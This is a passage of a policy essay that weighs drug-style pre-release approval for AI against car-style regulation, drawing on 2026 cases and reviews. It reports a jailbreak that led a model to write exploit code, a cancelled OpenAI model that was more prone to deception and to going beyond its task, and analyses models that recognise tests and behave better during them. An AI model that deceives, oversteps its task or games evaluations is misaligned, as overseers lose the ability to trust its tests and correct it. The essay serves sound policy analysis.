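Some government testing was already under way. In May the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

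Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), while the thresholds and the list of trusted partners stayed secret. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

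Keeping the test itself secret makes sense because developers who knew its contents could train their models to do well or badly on it. This reason does not apply to the rules about who may see a model and when.

### The model that came off the market after three days

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few approved organisations could use it, for defensive work.

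Three days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either version to any foreign national (Kahn, 2026). The department used export controls, which can restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners even inside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

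The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code.

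If this is right, the ban prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used one of the other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the government published no technical assessment that outsiders could compare with it.

To get the ban lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

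While the ban was in force, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the administration had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The Cato Institute calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but argues that the FDA at least must decide on technical grounds, within limits set by Congress, and that companies can appeal its decisions. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, without a public standard to meet.

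That criticism of the procedure is fair. Cato also claims that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but the Fable case is poor evidence for this. By Cato's account, Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and been assured that the model was safe. The ban also rested on export law and came seven weeks before the order's framework was ready. The case does show that the order's promise of no licensing gives companies little protection, because the government can use other powers.

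Fable 5 was already on sale, so the ban worked more like a recall than a refusal of approval. Ford took three months to begin repairs after recalling the Pinto, whereas Anthropic could shut off the model for every user at once and later give them all the same fix. A company can do this only while it runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy.

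### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI has delayed one model and cancelled another because of its own test results. In August it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. On the company's own scale, "critical" means that a model may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

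OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in stages in September. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI cancelled the model even though it was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human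 help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Ford's engineers also got bad results in their own tests before the Pinto went on sale, and Ford launched it anyway. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can respond differently without an order from a regulator. But the decision was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for Ford, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December.

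Jackson thinks that OpenAI deserves credit for withholding the model, but that a private company should not make that decision. No American law required OpenAI to withhold it, and its managers could have released it if they had judged the same test results acceptable.

### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. For models released before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

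Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. Finally, it must reduce any serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

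The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. It then gained powers to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, according to a news article on the website of Ted Lieu, a California congressman. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers do not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. The European Union therefore treats AI models much as the United States treats cars, although the EU does require approval for cars.

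### State laws and company promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessment and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

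The law counts only certain dangers as catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and only if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it learns of serious incidents.

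New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state law does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check whether a company kept its promises, but a company that promised little will pass more easily.

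The state fines are small for large AI companies. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the European maximum is $600 million. The American car-safety regulator can fine a carmaker more than $130 million. The state laws will probably have more effect through the disclosures they require than through fines, since investors, journalists and opposing lawyers can read a published framework.

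### Plans for a testing body

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

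US federal law requires most firms that deal in shares with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the authority. Underwriters Laboratories, which privately tests electrical goods, relies on retailers and building codes to push manufacturers to use it. If an AI testing body had neither kind of backing, a company that disliked its results could leave.

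Other proposals would involve outsiders earlier. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would make frontier developers embed outside evaluators in their development process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for evaluators to have "employee-like access". Elon Musk wants the leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. These competitors would have the skill to find faults, but also a commercial reason to exaggerate them.

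Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can spot problems but cannot by themselves change what companies do. She wants companies to have a duty to fix the faults testers find.

### Reporting incidents

Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The effect of these deadlines depends heavily on when they start. Carmakers have five working days to report a defect, but that period begins only once they have decided that the defect exists, and they can put off that decision, as General Motors did with its ignition switch.

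The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's definition includes the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, that leads to death or injury. It can also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It would not normally include a teenager harming himself after a long conversation with a chatbot.

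Reports are also of little use if nobody can act on them. A bill that Lieu was promoting in August would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models.

### The suits against OpenAI

Harm to individual users has mostly been dealt with in court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company also faces more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole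 industry.

These are still allegations, but the evidence should be better in one respect than it was for thalidomide. Many mothers could not remember whether they had taken a pill, whereas a chatbot's replies are usually recorded. It will be harder to prove that someone who died would otherwise have lived. The states may partly avoid this problem, because a claim that a company misled the public does not usually require proof of what caused a particular death.

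### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that a doctor checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

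The number of patients limits what doctors can learn at each stage. If a system makes a serious mistake with a fraction r of its patients, the chance of seeing no mistakes among n patients is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a model makes mistakes with 3 per cent of patients, the chance of seeing none in 100 patients is about 5 per cent. A clean record at the end of the first stage would be good evidence that the rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without a mistake, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Even a test on 500 patients would probably miss a mistake that harms one patient in 10,000.

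The state has made such rare harm less likely by letting the system prescribe only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. The list excludes isotretinoin, the acne pill that causes severe birth defects.

### Which parts resemble drug law, and which car law?

Most of these rules resemble the American system for cars, in which the maker decides when its product is ready and officials or courts act afterwards. But the car regulator writes the safety standard itself. Standard 301, for example, sets the crash-test speed and the amount of fuel that may leak. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each AI developer write its own framework, so two companies can both obey the law while accepting quite different risks.

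The White House order comes closer to drug review because officials can examine a model before customers use it. But it does not put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas drug law put it on the company that wanted to sell thalidomide.

Utah's pilot is the closest to modern drug law. The company needed the state's permission to begin, may use the system for only one purpose, and gets more freedom as evidence accumulates. This is practical partly because a doctor can judge whether an acne prescription is right. A similar test would be much harder to design for a general-purpose model, which people use for thousands of tasks.

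## Should AI models need approval before release, as drugs do?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for research behind modern AI, wants companies to convince a regulator that an AI product is safe before they release it. He said so on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026, shortly after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. He told the host, Nayeema Raza, that a company that invents a drug must persuade the FDA before selling it, which by his estimate takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. He thinks AI needs at least that much, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

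Hinton does not want to stop AI. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and said the drug comparison had come up at a private briefing for US senators. He also guessed that things could get much worse within a year or two, because companies already use AI to improve AI. He admitted this was speculation, and the case for approval does not depend on it.

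The idea predates Hinton's interview. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. The same year, 43 submissions to a federal inquiry on AI mentioned the FDA as an inspiration.

### The case for approval

The most detailed proposal is *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares general-purpose AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers. It concludes that the models are at least as complex as these devices and more novel, and that their risks might be just as severe.

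The institute wants a regulator to approve each general-purpose model before it goes on the market, because a fault in the model can spread to every product that other companies build on it. Some high-risk uses, such as medicine, might need separate approval. Developers would have to tell the regulator about large training runs in advance and let independent auditors examine their models.

All this would take money, and the institute says an AI regulator should have at least as much funding as the regulators for aviation or nuclear power. Britain's aviation regulator has more than 1,000 staff.

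The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that companies have a strong reason to produce good evidence if they cannot sell a product without it. Fines are a much weaker incentive because a rich company can budget for them. AI developers do test their models by trying to make them misbehave, but they choose the tests themselves, and these tests don't measure whether a model is useful.

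Drug companies have to show both safety and efficacy, and AI Now thinks AI policy has neglected efficacy. Suppose a company sells an AI tutor that sometimes teaches children false things. A regulator cannot decide how many mistakes to tolerate without knowing whether children learn more with the tutor than without it.

AI Now does not say whether the United States needs an "FDA for AI", but it thinks drug-style review suits finished applications much better than the general-purpose models they are built on, because a reviewer can check whether an application does its particular job. The Ada Lovelace Institute instead wants the main check to be on the model itself.

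Whether to review the model or a particular use of it depends on the danger. If a model can break into well-protected computer systems, that ability is dangerous in any product that gives people access to it, so reviewers should examine the model itself. But whether a model gives good advice about acne depends on the patients, the treatments it may prescribe and whether a doctor checks its work. Utah's pilot examines those things, and a general review of the model would probably miss them.

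### What AI writers infer from thalidomide

AI Now includes thalidomide in its history of drug scandals that led to stricter laws. It describes the drug as "previously approved in other countries", which is true of Canada but not of West Germany or Britain.

Most of thalidomide's victims lived in countries that had no effective drug review. The mistaken belief that German and British regulators carefully examined the drug and passed it weakens the case for approval, because it makes the disaster look like evidence that review usually fails.

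The lawyer Andrew Tutt, whom AI Now quotes, compares opaque algorithms to complex drugs and argues that governments could learn from the FDA's past crises instead of repeating them. But Congress passed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 after disasters had shown what the existing law lacked. A government that acts before the first AI disaster has to choose its tests without that evidence.

Kelsey's delay worked because doctors abroad found the cause of the injuries in the meantime. If every country held back a new AI model, nobody would learn from its use while they waited. Releasing it to a small group first would provide some experience, if someone watched for harm.

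The Pinto case supports a narrower rule requiring companies to give the regulator their own test results. AI developers would have to share results like those that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Objections to an "FDA for AI"

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics of AI licensing quoted by AI Now, call approval before release a "recipe for technological stagnation". Approval is difficult partly because nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A company tests a drug on patients with a particular disease, whereas people may use the same AI model to write software, understand a contract and cope with a bereavement.

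Supporters can reply that a reviewer does not have to examine every use. American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for conditions that the FDA never considered. An AI regulator could likewise check for a few serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave the rest to other laws. But approval would then mean much less than the public might assume, since a model could pass and still give terrible medical advice.

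AI models also change much faster than drugs. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra within about three months. If AI reviews took as long as the FDA's priority drug reviews did in 2003, the newest public model would always be about seven months behind the newest submitted one. The delays would not add up as long as the regulator could review several models at once. With 12 submissions a year, it would have about seven under review at any time.

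Regulators could reduce the delay by approving some changes in advance. Since 2022 American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, so that the manufacturer can make them without applying again. This would suit small updates to an AI model but would be risky for larger ones, because a new version can behave worse than the one it replaces. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose name suggests a minor update, behaved worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests.

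Any delay also keeps useful products from people, as it did with heart drugs in the 1960s and 1970s. With AI, people can usually keep using the previous model, so they lose only the improvement. That could still be a large loss if the new model is much better at medical research or at finding security flaws before criminals do. Giving hospitals, researchers or security teams early access would reduce the loss, but someone would have to choose who gets it.

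Both institutes acknowledge that the cost could favour large companies. Hinton's billion dollars would be 5 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion annually, but twenty years' revenue for one that takes in $50 million. However, drug companies spend most of that money on trials in people, and running copies of a model through thousands of test tasks should cost much less. The Ada Lovelace Institute also suggests lighter rules for small companies with few users.

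The most worrying objection is that officials could use a veto for political ends. They might delay a model because they disliked its answers about an election, or because its maker had criticised the government. Written criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would help, and Anthropic had none of these during the Fable 5 ban. An approval law that included them might therefore restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. Limiting the review to a few physical and cyber dangers would leave less room for abuse, though officials could still delay a company by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

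### What approval needs in order to work

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine these proposals in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

Required tests and a regulator's veto depend on each other. If the regulator has no veto, a company can report bad test results and release the product anyway. The regulator also has little to base a veto on unless it requires tests. The veto gives companies a lasting reason to behave well, because they will need approval for their next product too. This incentive could be strong in AI, where developers release new models often.

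Approval before release works for drugs because the FDA can usually tell what the product is, who is responsible for it and whether the company has tested it. Researchers also know many of the ways a drug can do harm. For example, they have long measured liver damage and can estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell found that AI fits these conditions poorly in several ways.

A regulator would have to decide when a changed AI model counts as a new product. A drug is a particular molecule, but an AI model can change after release, because other companies can retrain it on new data or connect it to software that lets it send emails and spend money. If every such change needs approval, the regulator will face thousands of applications. If none does, a harmless model could become a dangerous product without review. The company making the change may also know too little about the original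 model to test it properly.

The same problem makes it harder to learn from experience. Doctors can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but reports about an AI model may come from versions that behave quite differently.

With AI, we may be unable to list what might go wrong, let alone say how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers also tend to examine the disasters they have already imagined. But a regulator that always acted on the worst case it could imagine would never approve anything, and Carpenter and Ezell warn against that too.

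**Harm that spreads beyond users.** America's drug law protected most Americans from thalidomide while Germans were taking it. An American approval law for AI could not protect American hospitals from someone abroad who attacked them with an unapproved model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think countries need similar rules for AI much more than for drugs.

A drug that a company never sells is unlikely to hurt the public, but an AI model can be dangerous before release, because thieves might copy it or it might do harm while the company is using it. In July 2026 Anthropic used its most capable model only internally, so a rule about public release would not have covered it. Hinton said in his interview that a stored model does nothing by itself and that the danger begins when the company runs it, even for a safety test.

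A regulator could require approval before a large training run, or before a company uses a powerful model internally. Data-centre operators might notice large runs that a developer had not reported. Enforcement would be easiest if only a few companies could afford to build such models, though critics worry that this concentration would harm competition.

### What AI regulators could borrow from drug law

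Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. They point out that American drug regulation developed over many decades. The 1906 law gave the government no veto over most new drugs, and the later requirements depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Governments could begin with registration, safety reports and incident reports, as several have done since 2025, and use what they learn to design better tests.

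Drug regulators often rely on a result they can measure early and think predicts the outcome they care about. If a cancer drug shrinks tumours, for example, the FDA may approve it before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Similarly, an AI tester can measure whether a model can break into a practice network, without waiting for a real attack.

Testing a substitute for the outcome that matters can fail badly. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. Similarly, an AI model's score on a cyber test could be misleading if real attacks depended on skills the test didn't measure.

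Regulators can also approve a product and require more tests afterwards, but they have to enforce the requirement. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Finally, Carpenter and Ezell warn that trial and error is a poor way to learn if the first serious error is a catastrophe.

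### Could a model prove that it is safe?

The best evidence on this comes from a test of one company's safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models the company had on 15 July for dangers including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from less pervasive kinds.

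METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

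A regulator who accepted both conclusions would have to decide which mattered more. Officials could refuse a model on the evidence alone if the company had to prove that it was safe, but they could not stop it if they had to prove that it was dangerous. Kelsey was in much the same position when she found Merrell's evidence for thalidomide too weak.

Kelsey, however, could tell Merrell what to do about it. The company could run controlled trials, measure how much of the drug animals absorbed and follow patients who took it for months. Nobody has an equivalent list for misalignment, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic acknowledged that this might happen more often than it believed.

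Suppose that a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 1,000 real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance that it gets through 10,000 of them without a failure is tiny:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005, or about 1 in 22,000

Now suppose that it recognises 99 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 100 tests can then reveal the problem, and the chance of a clean record is:

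0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If an AI model behaved well only when it detected a test, the company could honestly report 10,000 successes that were almost worthless as evidence of how it would behave after release. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests, but an AI model might learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors.

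A public regulator could demand such evidence and keep it confidential, as the FDA does with drug makers' trade secrets. That would be a real improvement over voluntary review, but a regulator with full access might still be unable to settle the question. METR's evaluators saw the full evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

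### Comparing an AI model with thalidomide and the Pinto

The table compares the two products with an AI model that its developer runs on its own computers, using features that make review before sale more or less valuable:

| | Thalidomide | Ford Pinto | AI model run by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Mainly unborn children | People in the car | Users and people who never used it |
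| How soon does harm show? | About eight months later | In the crash | From seconds to years later |
| Can it be reversed? | No | Not deaths or severe burns | Sometimes |
| Can a fix reach products already released? | No, only a warning or withdrawal | Yes, but slowly | Yes, often within days |
| Does an accepted test exist? | Not in 1957 | A rear crash test, proposed in 1969 | For some abilities, but not for misalignment |

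The people an AI product harms may have had no say in using it. AI Now points out that organisations often buy AI systems to assess other people. An employer might choose software that unfairly rejects job applicants, and the applicants cannot switch to a better product. Pressure from customers will not protect them, just as it did not protect the children injured by thalidomide, so there is a good case for some outside check.

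How soon the harm appears depends on what the model does. A programmer may notice broken code the same afternoon, but a security flaw in working code could remain hidden for years. A developer can correct the model quickly in either case, but that does not repair the code the model has already written, just as withdrawing thalidomide did not help women who had already taken it.

The best reason to treat AI less strictly than drugs is that a developer can fix a model for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. When mistakes are easy to notice and undo, releasing a model and monitoring it closely will usually do more good than a long review.

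That argument fails for irreversible harm. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the developer can block the next request but cannot take back the instructions. The case for approval is strongest here, and approval is also more practical, because testers can measure whether a model has the knowledge or skill that such an attack needs. Testing whether a model would deceive its developers when it detected no monitoring is much harder. A sensible law might therefore require approval for a few dangerous abilities, and make companies disclose their evidence on misalignment until there is a test good enough to justify a pass or fail.

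### Models that nobody can recall

If a model turns out to be dangerous after its developer has published the weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people use it.

Suppose that a fault causes ten injuries a month and the developer discovers it after two months. If the developer runs the model itself, it can stop the harm at 20 injuries. If it has published the weights and half the users switch to the corrected version, the other half will suffer another five injuries a month. Over two years, the total is:

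20 + (5 × 22) = 130 injuries

This may still be too optimistic, because criminals would keep the dangerous version and could retrain it to remove its safeguards. A reviewer would therefore need to try removing the safeguards before approving publication, and judge the model by what it could do without them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants websites that host models to take down harmful ones and report those they cannot remove. This would make a dangerous model harder to find but would not delete copies people had already downloaded. Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators would find it especially hard to check what small companies were doing with openly released models.

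Publishing a model's weights has benefits too. Outside researchers can study the model, small companies can build on it cheaply, and hospitals can use it without sending patients' records to an AI company. If people can already download an equally capable model, refusing to approve another one prevents little harm. A regulator should therefore ask how much danger the new model adds.

When a model would add a serious danger, the developer could run it on its own computers for several months before publishing the weights. People would get most of the benefits during that time, and the developer could still correct faults or cancel publication. Because publication is permanent and waiting does little harm if the model proves safe, approval is easier to justify for the most capable open models than for models that developers can still switch off. But a country could enforce the rule only on developers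 under its jurisdiction, and its citizens could still download a model published elsewhere.
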